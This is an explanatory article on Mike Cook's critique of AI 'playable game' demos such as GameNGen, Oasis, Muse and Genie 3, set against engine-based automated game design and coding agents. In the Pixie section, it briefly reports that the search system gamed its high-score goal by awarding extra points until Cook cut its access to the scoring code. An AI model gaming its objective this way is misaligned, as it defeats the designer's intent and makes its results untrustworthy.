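# Mike Cook's critique of AI-generated game demos

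## Mike Cook and the three demos he was asked to judge

Mike Cook is a game designer and AI researcher at King's College London who has spent his career writing software that invents games. He has publicly disputed how much three recent AI "playable game" demos show about running or designing a game. Google's GameNGen (2024) imitates Doom, the 1993 shooter. Oasis (2024), from the start-up Decart and the chip designer Etched, imitates the block-building game Minecraft. Microsoft's Muse (2025) generates footage of Bleeding Edge, a team combat game from one of Microsoft's own studios. All three produce video that responds to a player's button presses, and none runs the original game's code.

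Cook's own work began when an academic who built AI for making art wondered aloud whether a program could design video games. Cook became obsessed with the idea, he recalls in *Meet*, a King's College London staff profile. During his doctorate at Imperial College London he built ANGELINA, a program that designed simple two-dimensional arcade games. One version took pictures and phrases from the day's headlines on a newspaper's website and themed a game around them, so Boris Johnson might suddenly appear in the middle of a level. In 2013 ANGELINA became the first software to enter a game jam, a contest to make a game on a set theme against the clock, according to Science News Explores' *AI, make me a video game*. Its entry, *To That Sect*, in which the player explored a red-walled maze, collecting boats and avoiding floating statues, did not come close to winning.

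ANGELINA works by search. Cook breaks a game into pieces, such as rules, art and music, and the program tries out combinations and keeps the best. Puck, which he released in 2022, does the same with the rules of grid puzzles. One piece reads "if you have three of the same objects in a row", and Puck has to complete the rule with a second piece, such as destroying the objects or turning them into something else. One of the resulting games is *Antitrust*, a sort of Connect Four in reverse. Cook joined King's College London as a senior lecturer in September 2022. The university's *AI researcher and game designer, Dr Michael Cook, joins the Department* (2022) lists his two fields as automated game design, which is research on software that invents rules, levels or whole games, and computational creativity, which involves trying to build systems that act creatively and thinking through what that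 means. On the social network Bluesky, Cook (2025) announced Pixie, a plugin that invents new mechanics for other people's games.

Cook is not a neutral party, then. He knows automated game design from his own work, and the demos come from a rival branch of AI that has taken most of the public's attention. Puck runs on a home computer, and *Puck* emphasizes individual users and small communities. He told Science News Explores that large generative models are more like the giant robot suits in anime, because only one person gets to drive and the machine is too complex to really understand.

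### What a game engine does, and what the demos do instead

A game engine is the software that runs a game. It reads the player's input, updates the game state and draws the picture, repeating this loop many times a second. The game state is the stored facts about the game in progress, such as where everyone is standing, how much health the player has left and which doors are open. Programmers write the rules for updating and drawing by hand.

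*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind GameNGen, expresses this in notation. A rule *p*(new state | action, old state) gives the next state, and a drawing rule *V* turns that state into an image. For Doom, the state is the contents of the program's memory, the actions are key presses, and *V* is the rendering code. *V* discards much of the state, because the memory holds the whole level while the screen shows only the part in front of the player.

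Next-frame prediction replaces both rules with one learned function, *q*(next image | earlier images, actions so far), which has no term for the game's state. The model can carry information forward only through recent images, recent key presses and the general patterns it learned in training. Suppose a player opens a door, fights round the corner for a while and comes back. An engine looks up whether the door is open. If the door is no longer in a next-frame model's window, the model has to generate whatever usually appears in footage of that sort of corridor, which may well be right.

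The idea of a world model, a model that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions, is older than these demos. Neural imitations of Doom go back to at least 2018. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces a line from GameGAN, an early imitation of Doom and Pac-Man, through DIAMOND, which applied the newer technique of diffusion to Atari games, to GameNGen.

### GameNGen

The Google team needed more footage to train their model than they could collect from people, so they first trained an agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, to play Doom. They recorded its sessions from early random play through to competent play. They designed the agent's reward to produce footage that resembled human play, or at least covered a wide variety of situations, rather than to achieve high scores. This reward is the only part of the method specific to Doom. The team took 70 million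 training examples from the recordings, at 320 by 240 pixels.

A second model makes the pictures. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture is left. The team adapted Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available text-to-image generator, by replacing the text prompt with codes for the recent key presses. The model also receives the recent frames, in compressed form, alongside the noise. They trained it to reproduce the next frame in the recording.

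Keeping this stable over time took some care, because the model trains on real earlier frames but in play works from its own output, so each small error feeds into the next prediction. Before the team fixed this, the picture degraded badly after 20 to 30 frames with the player standing still. They added random noise to the training frames and gave the model the noise level, and it learned to correct faulty input. They also retrained the component that turns compressed frames back into pixels, because the original garbled small details, especially in the status bar at the bottom of Doom's screen.

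The result runs at 20 frames per second on a single TPU, Google's own AI chip. Each frame takes 50 milliseconds, with 10 for each of the model's four denoising steps and 10 for decoding the picture. Image generators normally need dozens of steps. Valevski and colleagues suspect that four are enough here because Doom has a limited range of images and the previous frames largely determine the next one.

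Their headline figure for quality is a PSNR of 29.4 decibels. PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares a generated image with the true one pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

where 255 is the highest value a pixel can take. Higher is better, and an extra 10 decibels means a squared error ten times smaller. A score of 29.4 works out at a typical error of about 9 levels out of 255, and the team liken it to a JPEG saved at a quality setting of 20 to 30. This is a score for one step, though. The model gets a history of real frames and predicts a single new one. Once it runs on its own output, its version of events departs from the recorded one within a few steps, mostly because tiny differences in movement speed add up, and comparing pixels stops being very informative.

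For that reason the team also asked people. Ten raters saw 130 short clips of the simulation side by side with the real game and had to pick out the real one. They were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. In another 150 comparisons, using three-second clips from after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous play, the score was 50%. It would be strange if the fakes became harder to spot as errors piled up. With 150 comparisons, luck alone can move the score by about 8 points either way, so the drop may be due to chance.

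It's still an impressive result for image quality. *World Models* describes it as "indistinguishable from the real game by human evaluators", which is a bit more than the numbers support, and the GameNGen team admit that they could often spot the real game after a few seconds of play. The test also misses some errors because the raters watched rather than played, and someone who sees three seconds of a corridor can't know whether the monster in it died a minute ago.

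GameNGen's memory is about as short as those clips. It receives the last 64 frames and the last 64 actions, which cover a little over three seconds. The team trained versions with histories of 1 to 64 frames and found that going from one frame to two helped a lot, but later additions helped less and less. This led them to think that a longer memory would need a different architecture or training scheme. They also report that much of the game state lasts far longer than three seconds, probably in part because Doom displays health and ammunition on the screen, so the model can read the current counts from recent frames.

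Valevski and colleagues present GameNGen as an answer to "one important question on the path towards a new paradigm for game engines", in which software generates games much as it now generates images. They say that how to create entirely new games from human input is a bigger question and remains open. GameNGen imitates one existing game, Doom, and depended on it at every stage. The agent needed a working copy to play before there was any footage to learn from. Cook has made no known public remark on GameNGen.

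### Oasis

Decart released Oasis to the public on 31 October 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *Oasis (Minecraft clone)*. *No Game Engine Required* explains that the system works on the same principle, generating one frame at a time from the user's keystrokes, mouse movements and the preceding frames. It learned from millions of hours of online video of Minecraft gameplay. The picture is 360 lines high and runs at 20 frames per second on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. PC Gamer's *AI-generated Minecraft unveiled, showcasing AI's unlimited ability to copy things but worse* remarked on how much hardware that is for a game most computers run easily.

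Unlike the raters in Google's test, the public could play Oasis for as long as they liked, and the forgetting was obvious. The developer Simon Willison wrote in *Genie 2*, a blog note from December 2024, that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground produces a new world. Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told Science News Explores that the same thing happens if you walk up to a wall and back away. One YouTuber's village house turned into a mountain. In all these cases, a screen full of sky or stone contains almost no information about where the player is, and the model has no stored map, so it can only generate a plausible bit of Minecraft.

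Decart nevertheless described Oasis, in a statement that PC Gamer quoted, as "internally simulating physics, game rules, and graphics". That description is generous, because although the footage often looks as if rules were at work, they can stop applying when the player looks up, unlike the rules of Minecraft. 80 Level's otherwise hostile report, *This AI-Generated Game Blatantly Plagiarizes Minecraft Without Crediting the Original Game Once*, acknowledged that the makers did also call the release a "technical demo".

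Their promises for the future depended heavily on hardware. The two companies said Sohu, a chip Etched was designing, would improve performance tenfold and raise the resolution to 4K. Siddharth Garg, an engineer at New York University, was "very skeptical" of the tenfold gain, according to NYU Tandon's *This AI-generated version of Minecraft may represent the future*. Faster chips might allow a longer window of past frames, but higher resolution alone would not bring back the village. Garg's colleague Julian Togelius, who researches AI and games, called the approach "an answer in search of a question" in NYU Tandon's *The first entirely AI-generated video game is insanely weird and fun*, though he saw some potential in it for controlling characters and generating worlds.

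In his one direct comment on Oasis, Cook told Science News Explores in 2025 that it is like "a dream of what Minecraft is, or a memory of what it is", and said, "It isn't an actual game." The comparison fits how the model works fairly well, because the model has learned what Minecraft looks like but has no Minecraft world to refer to. But Cook also said in the same interview that generated worlds could help robots and AI agents practise skills for the real world.

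### Muse

Microsoft released Muse in February 2025, with a paper in *Nature*. Muse is the company's first World and Human Action Model (WHAM), a type of model that "can generate game visuals, controller actions, or both", according to Microsoft Research's *Introducing Muse*. Unlike GameNGen and Oasis, which need a player's input, Muse can generate the controller actions itself.

In *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation*, Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues used training data from around 500,000 anonymised sessions of people playing Bleeding Edge. The sessions covered all seven of the game's maps and added up to more than seven years of continuous play. Press accounts give differing totals. Science News Explores and NYU Tandon's *Microsoft's Muse AI edits video games on the fly* give 500,000 hours, while NYU Tandon's *Are AI-generated video games really on the horizon?* gives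 100,000. Seven years is about 61,000 hours, so the larger number looks like a count of sessions misreported as hours.

Muse is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and it treats play as a kind of text. An encoder turns each image, 300 by 180 pixels, into 540 tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 16,384, and the state of the controller becomes another 16. The model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, learns to predict the next token in a sequence of alternating images and actions. Its window of 5,560 tokens holds exactly ten images with their actions, or one second of play, which is a third of what GameNGen gets.

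Microsoft Research demonstrated the model with clips that started from one second of real play and continued for nine seconds. The model also received the controller actions that a human player had made during those nine seconds, and had to predict what the screen would have displayed in response. Kanervisto and colleagues also present sequences that stay coherent for up to two minutes. Togelius, who had been cool about Oasis, praised this coherence, telling NYU Tandon that Muse had "unprecedented temporal coherence and fidelity".

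The *Nature* paper proposes a fairly modest use for the model: ideation, the early stage when a team is trying out ideas. The model comes with a prototype editing tool for that purpose. In an example from Science News Explores, a designer sketches a level with platforms leading up to a treasure chest, feeds the sketch to the model, and watches whether the generated player finds the platforms. Xbox, Microsoft's games division, went much further and spoke of making older games accessible to future generations on new devices. In February 2025, the model covered only one game and produced a picture about a fortieth the size of a full-HD screen. It was trained on several years' worth of recordings, which Microsoft had only because the game was already finished and people had been playing it. Cook replied on his blog, and most of what he has written about demos of this kind concerns Muse.

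## Generating footage compared with running a game

Cook's main technical objection to Muse is that its makers had to work hard to achieve the stability that games already have. In Eurogamer's feature on the model, which survives in part as Gamernet's *If Muse isn’t creating games, then what is it creating*, he stresses that "it's generating images" and not code. Objects can vanish from generated images, and characters can walk through walls. In a running game, these things happen only because of a bug, since the game's stored state includes both the object and the wall.

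He made the same point to New Scientist, in an article reposted as Kowatek's *Microsoft wants to use generative AI tool to help make video games*. He said a tool that tests a game by running its code has none of these problems, so the Muse team were "solving problems that generative AI has itself introduced". He found the steadiness of the footage impressive but thought developers might prefer more control.

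The argument assumes that there is a game to run, and that running it gives a designer at least as much information as the footage would. Cook's own example is a good test of both assumptions.

### A jump pad in a picture and a jump pad in a level

A jump pad throws any character who steps on it into the air. In a blog post that Push Square (2025) quotes, Cook explains that developers could add a jump pad and have Muse generate footage of someone playing from that point. He describes this as editing "a game level", which slightly overstates the change, because the designer pastes a picture of a jump pad into a still image from Bleeding Edge and the level itself stays the same.

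Muse then generates the gameplay that follows. Each prediction is partly random, so the designer can generate a batch of different clips from the same starting image. In some, the character might run to the pad and fly up to a ledge.

Those clips show the designer how people have tended to play in similar scenes. If the character heads for the pad in most of them, real players might well notice it too. The designer learns much less about the pad itself. A picture doesn't specify launch force, so the model has to base the height of the jump on other pads in the recordings, and a designer who wants a pad twice as strong has no obvious way to draw that. If the ledge was off screen at the start, the model may also have made it up.

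Bleeding Edge already has jump pads, so a designer working in the engine can add one to a level without making new art or writing new code. The designer sets the pad's strength, starts the game and walks onto it, and the game's physics determines where the character lands. If the pad throws players out of the map, the designer has found a real fault. In generated footage, a character on the wrong side of a wall could mean a hole in the level or just a bad prediction, and the designer would have to run the game to find out which.

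Running the game can mislead too, mostly because of who is playing. A designer testing a new pad knows where it is and what it's for. A bot might never step on it, or might use it more precisely than any human could. Bleeding Edge is played four against four, so it takes eight people to find out how the pad affects a match.

Muse can help here because it learned its controller actions from people. Kanervisto and colleagues tested how human those actions are using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least change needed to turn one collection of data into another. The distance between samples of 10,000 generated actions and 10,000 human ones was close to that between two random samples of human play. This test only compares the overall mix of button presses, so a model could score well even if it pressed buttons at the wrong moments.

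A studio could also use Muse only to choose button presses, by feeding it images from the real game and sending the presses back to the engine. Cook's objection wouldn't apply to that use.

### How Microsoft measured stability

The *Nature* paper tests two properties that a running game has by default. Consistency is how well the footage obeys the game's rules and stays coherent over time. Persistency is how well the footage that follows an edited image preserves what the user added.

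For consistency, the team took 1,024 ten-second clips of human play that they had kept out of the training data. They had the model generate its own version of each clip from the opening second and the player's button presses. They then compared the two sets of clips using Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). This measure relies on a separate neural network that turns each clip into a list of numbers describing its content and motion:

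FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average of those lists in each set, Σ is their covariance (how the numbers vary together), and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same averages and covariances score zero.

FVD scores improved as the team used more computing power for training, and the largest model scored better than the smaller ones. Kanervisto and colleagues attributed the largest model's gain to its sharper images, which have little to do with whether characters walk through walls. However, they also checked FVD against human judgement. Two people reviewed three generated sequences, 300 frames in all, at three stages in the training of a smaller model. They marked whether the level kept its shape, whether the character obeyed the controls, and whether it reacted properly to features such as stairs and walls. All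 three improved with training, as FVD did.

That is encouraging, but three sequences are limited evidence for the team's conclusion that a good score means the mechanics are "modelled correctly and consistently over time". FVD also compares whole sets of clips, so the score barely changes with the rare failures that a designer testing a level is often looking for.

For persistency, the team pasted a power cell (an object from the game), another character or a jump pad into images from the game. They gave the model one, five or ten edited images and generated one second of footage. Seven of the paper's authors then judged whether the addition was still recognisable, without knowing how many edited images the model had received. The paper gives these success rates for one and five images:

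| Added element | One edited image | Five edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Power cell | 58% | 86% |
| Character | 45% | 85% |
| Jump pad | 58% | 98% |

Using ten images instead of five brought no substantial further gain. The jump pad figures represent 23 and 39 successes out of 40 clips each, and those 40 clips started from only four scenes.

In an engine, the pad would still be there every time after a single edit. The 98% was also measured without anyone touching the pad. The team had the player's character stand still, with no buttons pressed, to study persistence on its own. The test therefore measures whether a picture of a jump pad stays on the screen for a second, not whether the pad throws anyone into the air. The paper includes examples of added things taking part in the action, such as an opponent who attacks the player and does damage, but gives no figure for how often this happens.

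One of the pads that persisted less often was smaller than a real one would be. It was also in an unusual place on the map, which is the kind of place a designer would want to try out.

### What 27 game creators asked for

Kanervisto and colleagues chose these properties after interviewing 27 people from eight studios. They recruited the studios through a Microsoft programme for start-ups and picked only those that already used AI tools or planned to, so the participants were fairly receptive to AI. Groups of three or four colleagues spent 90 minutes on a video call exploring a mock-up, in which they could change a scene with text, drawings or example images. The mock-up gave scripted responses, and none of the participants was judging Muse.

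The creators wanted new ideas that still fitted a game's physics, style and story. They said they worked through many small changes, often without knowing what they wanted until they saw it. One executive complained that generative AI still wasn't good at "following specific rules and mechanics". The paper cites earlier research by Cook and a colleague to support the point that variety is of little use without consistency.

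This mostly supports Cook, since the executive was complaining about generative AI, not game engines. But the interviews also explain why someone might want a preview before there is anything to run. The head of a small studio described how the team made a vampire character. An artist sketched it, then spent several days sculpting a 3D model. An animator prepared the model for movement, and a programmer worked on its behaviour for about a month. The level designer started only after all this was done. A rough clip on the first day could have saved some of that time.

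Cook's advice to run the game doesn't help on that first day. Muse wouldn't help either, because it was trained only on Bleeding Edge and the team tested it only with things that Bleeding Edge already contains. Developers can easily try those things in the engine.

### Testing ideas by running the game

Cook's own research instead uses software that proposes ideas and tests them in the real game. In *Pixie*, Cook (2025) explains how his plugin does this in Unity, one of the most popular game engines. A developer labels the parts of the code that Pixie may use and adds hooks, which are points where the game will call code that Pixie has written. The developer also provides a test level, a numerical goal, and usually a way to play the level automatically.

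Pixie then fills each hook with a few random lines of code, compiles them while the game is running, and scores the result after an automatic playthrough. The best candidates go on to the next round, along with altered copies of them and some entirely new ones. Cook used 15 to 20 candidates and 8 to 10 rounds.

One of Cook's test games was a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy a wall of bricks. He wanted ideas for power-ups, so he set a high score as the goal and wrote a simple automatic player that always kept the bat under the ball. Pixie often awarded extra points, so Cook removed its access to the scoring code. Pixie also produced a ball that grows every time it hits a brick. At a certain size, the growth pushes the ball into another brick, which makes it grow again, and the chain reaction clears the board. Cook presents this as an interesting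 idea with an obvious flaw that a human would have to fix.

He later tried Pixie on a clone of Arkanoid, a game very similar to Breakout. All the bricks in this clone share one collision shape, whereas each brick in the Breakout version has its own. The two behave identically in normal play, but once the ball is big enough to touch two bricks at once, the Arkanoid clone stops registering further hits. Pixie's solution was a ball that grows only when it hits a wall, which happens less often and so keeps the ball from getting too big.

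This is a clear case for running the code. Footage of ordinary play contains no evidence of how the bricks detect collisions, so a model trained on it would have no basis for predicting that the same idea works in one game and jams the other.

The evaluation of Pixie is limited, however. Cook showed clips to 17 game developers and asked them for ratings from 1 to 5. The growing ball scored 3.94 for surprise, against 1.71 and 2.65 for two power-ups designed by people. It scored only 2.12 for whether a game could use it unchanged, but 4.35 for whether the developers could think of a way to improve it. In Dodgeball, a game about avoiding bouncing balls, Pixie's ideas were rather less surprising than the human ones and scored higher for usability than its Breakout ideas had. Cook picked the clips himself and told the developers which ideas came from Pixie. None of them used the plugin or played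 the results, and Cook was still planning a study in which developers would try it.

Like the bot on the jump pad, Pixie has trouble with players. When Cook asked for mechanics that would lower the score in Breakout, it usually suggested shrinking the ball. The automatic player scored less because a small ball hits fewer bricks, but the test couldn't detect that a person would also struggle to see it. Many designers can't write an automatic player, and Cook concedes that for many games doing so is still a research problem. Pixie also can't yet write loops or conditions, so its code is too simple for some jobs. In a clone of the action game Vampire Survivors, it struggled to invent weapons that killed enemies.

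Cook accepts that a language model could replace Pixie's code generator. He avoided using one partly to keep Pixie cheap and independent of outside companies, and partly because he suspects language models are too conservative for this kind of exploration. *Mortar* (2026), which cites Pixie, has a language model write mechanics as code and judges them by the gameplay they make possible. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists a system called PlayCraft that revises the code of browser games and tests them with an agent that sees only the screen. Such agents could eventually replace hand-written automatic players, which would remove one of the biggest obstacles to using systems like Pixie.

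### When a learned simulation could be faster

Running a game many times takes a while. Julian Togelius told NYU Tandon that engines are "complicated, messy things" and slow to simulate with, because "they're not built for that". In Pixie, for example, twenty candidates over ten rounds make 200 tests, and in Dodgeball Cook ran each test six times, for a total of 1,200 playthroughs. If each lasted a minute at normal speed, the search would take 20 hours. A search for a big online game with eight players per match would take far longer.

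A learned simulation could in principle do this much faster, especially if it predicted outcomes without drawing every frame. The demos don't yet provide evidence of that. GameNGen and Oasis both need far more powerful hardware than the games they imitate. Studios can also speed up an engine by switching off the graphics, though that may take a lot of work in a large commercial game.

Togelius acknowledges the other limit: "if you move far beyond what's been recorded, simulations generally stop behaving well". So his point holds best when a designer wants to compare thousands of small variations on familiar situations in a game that has stopped changing and has a huge stock of recordings. Even then, it would be wise to test the best variations in the real game. His point is much weaker for a game in development, because each new rule makes the old recordings a little more out of date. If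 a designer made the ball in Breakout grow, for example, no existing recording would show it. Cook's critique would therefore be hard to dispute for most design work.

### Whether interactive footage is a game

In April 2025 Microsoft released a public browser demo of a model of this kind, based on the 1997 shooter Quake II. The model, WHAMM, was a more efficient relative of Muse and learned from about a week of footage, according to Edge's *Artificial hope* (2025). Hitmarker found the picture extremely blurry and the controls so delayed that the demo was unplayable at times. WHAMM's window covered nine frames, or 0.9 seconds, so a player who turned away from something and back could find a different level there. Microsoft did say it didn't intend the demo to "fully replicate the actual experience" of Quake II, as Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft’s Quake 2 AI experiment sparks negative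 reactions* reported.

Eurogamer asked Cook and Katja Hofmann, who led the Muse project at Microsoft, whether Muse generates video games. Both essentially answered no, according to Gamernet's copy of the feature. Cook added that "it gets a bit philosophical at some point".

Someone who streams a game from a distant server also receives only video that responds to button presses, so being video can't be what disqualifies the Quake II demo. But the server is running the game, and it keeps track of monsters behind the player. Togelius has described Muse to NYU Tandon as "essentially a neural game engine", which is fair in the sense that it turns input into pictures. An engine also stores the state of the world, however, and the demo can reliably carry over only what is still visible in the last nine frames.

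Few rules can work under these conditions, because a locked door is only an obstacle if it stays locked and killing a monster is only an achievement if it stays dead. A player could still invent a game, such as trying to reach a particular room before the level rearranged itself. But the player would have to keep score, because nothing in the software would record whether the attempt had succeeded.

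## Whether a model trained on footage can design a new game

Cook's other argument against Muse, which would apply even if the footage were perfectly stable, is that the model could generate only Bleeding Edge, not a new game. In the New Scientist article that Kowatek reposted, Cook called this "a long, long way away" from AI systems that design games on their own.

Cook said games set themselves apart by "changing systems and introducing new conceptual level ideas", which makes it very hard for machine learning to invent anything beyond its training data. A model has thousands of examples of what games have in common, but none of what the next game will do differently, which is what a designer is there to supply.

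Cook thought it unclear whether the limit was inherent in the model or whether training data from other games could overcome it. Katja Hofmann and her team hoped that later versions would produce new scenarios and levels and work for different games. Cook expected this to be a significant challenge because modern games are so complex. On whether models can be creative, Hofmann told Eurogamer she was "quite firmly on the side that they are not", according to Gamernet's copy of the feature.

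### Reproducing, varying and inventing

People who talk about AI "making games" may mean any of three abilities. A model can reproduce a game by generating footage that resembles it, as GameNGen and Oasis do. It can vary a game by rearranging familiar parts. The third ability is invention, which means proposing a rule the game has never had and finding out whether it is worth playing with. Muse reproduces Bleeding Edge and can vary it a little. In the post that Push Square quotes, Cook described Muse's editing tool as working with "existing game concepts", and the jump pad is one of those.

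A hypothetical gun in Bleeding Edge shows how much these abilities differ. Its shots land ninety seconds after the player pulls the trigger, at the spot where the player was aiming. It would be useless against anyone in view. A team would have to fire at a place and then get their opponents to stand there ninety seconds later, perhaps by retreating from it on purpose. The other team might hear the shot and start counting. The gun could be clever or just annoying, and it's hard to tell which without playing with it.

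Muse couldn't help much with this gun, because attacks in its training recordings take effect almost at once. If a designer pasted in a picture of the new weapon, the model would most likely generate an ordinary attack. A model that was trained on thousands of games and could also take a written description might well generate a convincing delayed explosion, since plenty of games contain time bombs and slow artillery.

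But extra recordings wouldn't fix the memory problem. Muse works from one second of play. While the shell is in flight, the screen may show no sign of it, and the trigger pull dropped out of the model's window 89 seconds before the landing. The model would need a much longer memory or somewhere to store the fact that the gun was fired. So even for a single gun, Cook's open question has a mixed answer. More data could teach a model what a delayed explosion looks like, but showing it at the right time depends on how the model is built.

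### What designing involves, according to Cook

Cook has since argued, in *Game Design Is Generative Design* (2025), that designing a game is a form of generative design, which he defines as using randomness, simulation or complex algorithms as part of a creative work. The familiar example in games is procedural generation, in which software builds content from rules. Minecraft's programmers wrote rules for terrain and will never see most of the landscapes those rules produce. Cook thinks game design and generative design are the same, and that designers of games and designers of generators should share tools and vocabulary.

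The paper draws on surveys of 261 players and 126 game designers, and aims partly to make generative techniques less intimidating to people in the industry. It also introduces the term "procedural gameplay system" for a subset of the generative systems in games. According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), an analysis of reviews on the games store Steam, Cook sees procedural generation as an expression of a designer's intent, not a production tool to add once the design is finished. The analysis found that players were more accepting of AI that responds to them, for example in dialogue, than of AI that replaces artists, voice actors and translators.

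Cook's paper is about procedural generation, but the idea also helps explain why footage is a poor starting point for design. The rules of chess fit on a page or two and produce every match ever played. The ninety-second gun is also a single rule, and its value depends on the thousands of matches it would produce. Footage is a sample of matches played under existing rules. A model can learn from it to generate more of the same kind, but a designer wants to change a rule and find out how the matches change. This seems a better reason for doubt than a shortage of data, because it would still hold if Microsoft had recorded every session of Bleeding Edge ever played.

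Researchers in automated game design start from the rules instead. Nelson, Togelius and colleagues, in a textbook chapter that Cook co-wrote, say a rule generator needs an encoding, which is a way of writing rules down so that software can change them, and an evaluation function, which scores the results. For the gun, the encoding might represent the delay as a number from 0 to 120 seconds, and the evaluation function might reward close matches in which both teams used the gun. The software could then find that a delay of twenty seconds works better than one of ninety. Muse has no setting for the delay and no measure of whether a match was good.

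This method still depends on people, who decide what can vary and what counts as good. Nelson and colleagues see that as a strength, because these choices can capture a designer's expertise and style. But it means Cook's own field hasn't produced a system that designs games entirely without human help either.

Cook himself has pointed out that rules aren't everything in a game. *Formalizing Non-Formalism* (Cook, 2015) examined automated game design's tendency to concentrate on rules, objectives and challenge. Some games are memorable mainly as places to be in, and a model that generates images might be more useful for designing those.

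It would also be unfair to expect more originality from software than from most people. In an undated interview, *Entrevista com Mike Cook por Marcus Repa*, Repa asked Cook whether independent games still had room for innovation. Cook thought they had never been more vibrant. He also recalled reviewing open-source games made with Unity and being surprised at how many were clones of infinite runners, mobile games in which a character runs until it hits something. A model that could only vary existing games would still do what many human developers do.

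### The cost of recordings

Georgios Yannakakis, of the Institute of Digital Games at the University of Malta, raised a more practical objection in the New Scientist article. He found it promising that Microsoft had designed Muse with developers in mind. But he said Microsoft had spent seven years collecting data and training models, and asked, "would an actual game studio afford [to do] this?"

The seven years, though, are everyone's playing time added together. A game with a thousand people online at any moment would accumulate that much in two and a half days. The amount of data required also fell quickly. By Edge's figures, the Quake II model WHAMM needed less than 0.3% as much footage as Muse. WHAMM's output was blurry and lost track of earlier frames, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the reduction still weakens the part of the objection that concerns data.

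Cheaper training doesn't help a studio that has nothing to record. Quake II had been finished for decades when Microsoft collected the footage. A studio can't record the ninety-second gun until somebody has built it, and by then the developers can play with it. Yannakakis didn't make this point, and it is harder to answer than the objection about money. The most obvious way around the problem is a general model that has already learned from other material and can generate a new world from a description.

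### Genie 3 and Project Genie

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025. The model generates a world from a typed description, and the user can move around in it. The picture is 720 lines high, twice as many as in Oasis, and runs at 24 frames per second, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025). The user can also type during play to change the weather or add objects and characters.

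Like the earlier demos, Genie 3 generates one frame after another, but it has a much longer memory. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that its visual memory reaches back as far as a minute, nearly twenty times as long as GameNGen's, and that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes. In their example, the trees beside a building stay the same as they go in and out of view, even though the system has no explicit 3D model of the scene.

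A frame-by-frame model doesn't have to be limited to one game. That answers part of the question Cook left open about Muse, and it partly achieves what Hofmann hoped for, although a different company built the model. It also weakens Cook's objection about vanishing objects, at least for short sessions.

Genie 3 makes less difference to the argument about inventing rules. DeepMind tested Genie 3's worlds with SIMA, an agent that pursues goals in 3D environments. The researchers supplied the goals without giving Genie 3 any information about them, and the model only generated what would follow from each of the agent's movements. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list a restricted range of actions among the model's limitations, and say that interactions between several independent agents are still a research problem. Both limitations would affect an eight-player match with a delayed gun. A user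 could fake the gun by waiting ninety seconds and typing in an explosion, but then the user would be enforcing the rule instead of the model.

Julian Togelius, who had dismissed Oasis and praised Muse, tried Genie 3 before its announcement. *Genie 3 and the future of neural game engines* (Togelius, 2025) calls it by far the most advanced model of its kind yet. Requests close to its training data worked best. He could drive a car or walk around as a mutant squirrel, but nobody would choose the results over a good game. Stranger requests produced more visual glitches and much more interesting results. When he asked for a photorealistic, real-life Tetris, he got one of the "fully realized interactive fever dreams", as he calls them.

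Genie 3 can apparently produce scenes unlike any existing game, which complicates Cook's claim that it is very hard for such systems to get beyond their training data. Togelius thinks designers could already use such scenes to find new scenarios and mechanics, which they would then rebuild in an engine. The model would supply the scene, and a person would work out what rule it might suggest and whether that rule is fun.

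Togelius also found the model hard to steer. A small change to the prompt often didn't change what he expected it to, and each attempt was partly "a jump into the unknown". He doesn't expect this technology to replace engines, because teams of developers need to make small, precise edits without disturbing each other's work. A designer who wanted to cut the gun's delay from ninety seconds to eighty would need to make such an edit. A reviewer of Cook's book *Next Level*, an introduction to procedural generation, similarly concluded that generative AI often fails to provide the structured randomness that designers get from algorithms (Game Industry Library, 2026).

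Google opened Genie 3 to paying users on 29 January 2026 through a website called Project Genie. At launch it was limited to adults in the United States who subscribed to the company's AI Ultra plan, and each visit to a world lasted at most 60 seconds, according to the encyclopedia entry *Genie (world model)*. A visit would therefore end before the ninety-second gun went off. People used the site to imitate Nintendo games, including Super Mario 64. These imitations are still reproductions, though they reflect what users asked for as much as what the model could do.

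Peters (2026), in *AI can't make good video game worlds yet*, called Project Genie underwhelming and pointed out that games have generated their own worlds since at least Rogue in 1980. Naavik, which analyses the games business, argued that world models and engines solve different problems, because engines provide stable worlds and predictable simulation. Tim Sweeney, the head of the engine maker Epic, expects "constant leapfrogging" between the two approaches until they combine. Epic has an obvious interest in engines surviving, but at least one other company, Roblox, has already announced a combined system, in which a video model redraws a running game. Game Industry Library considers this expensive and technically difficult. The gun would work in such a system because the underlying game could keep track of the shell, but the designer would again be writing rules for an engine.

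Cook has made no known public remark on Genie 3 or Project Genie.

### Agents that write the game's code

By the second half of 2026, the strongest evidence against "a long, long way" came from coding agents rather than models trained on footage. Coding agents are language models that write program files, run them and correct the errors. Willison (2026), the developer who had noticed the forgetting in Oasis, has been using them to build whole games.

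In August he gave two agents the same premise about a team of raccoons who carry out heists, which an older language model had written for him in 2022. Claude Fable 5 built a working game in which a single raccoon collects coins and fish in a back yard. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, took 52 minutes and produced what Willison considered a much better game, in which the player explores a museum, rescues two other raccoons, and stacks all three to break a golden sardine out of its case. At full prices the session would have cost $23.28.

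These agents write ordinary game code. The program stores where the raccoons are and whether the case is broken, so Cook's objection to generated footage doesn't apply. Yannakakis's objection about recordings doesn't apply to the agents either, because they can write a game without footage of it.

The ninety-second gun is also fairly simple to write. When the player fires, the program adds an entry to a list with the target's position and a landing time ninety seconds later. On every pass through its loop, the game checks the list, sets off an explosion for each entry that is due, and deletes that entry. The rule works however unusual it is, and changing the delay means changing one number. An agent can therefore build a mechanic that appears in no footage, if someone has described it.

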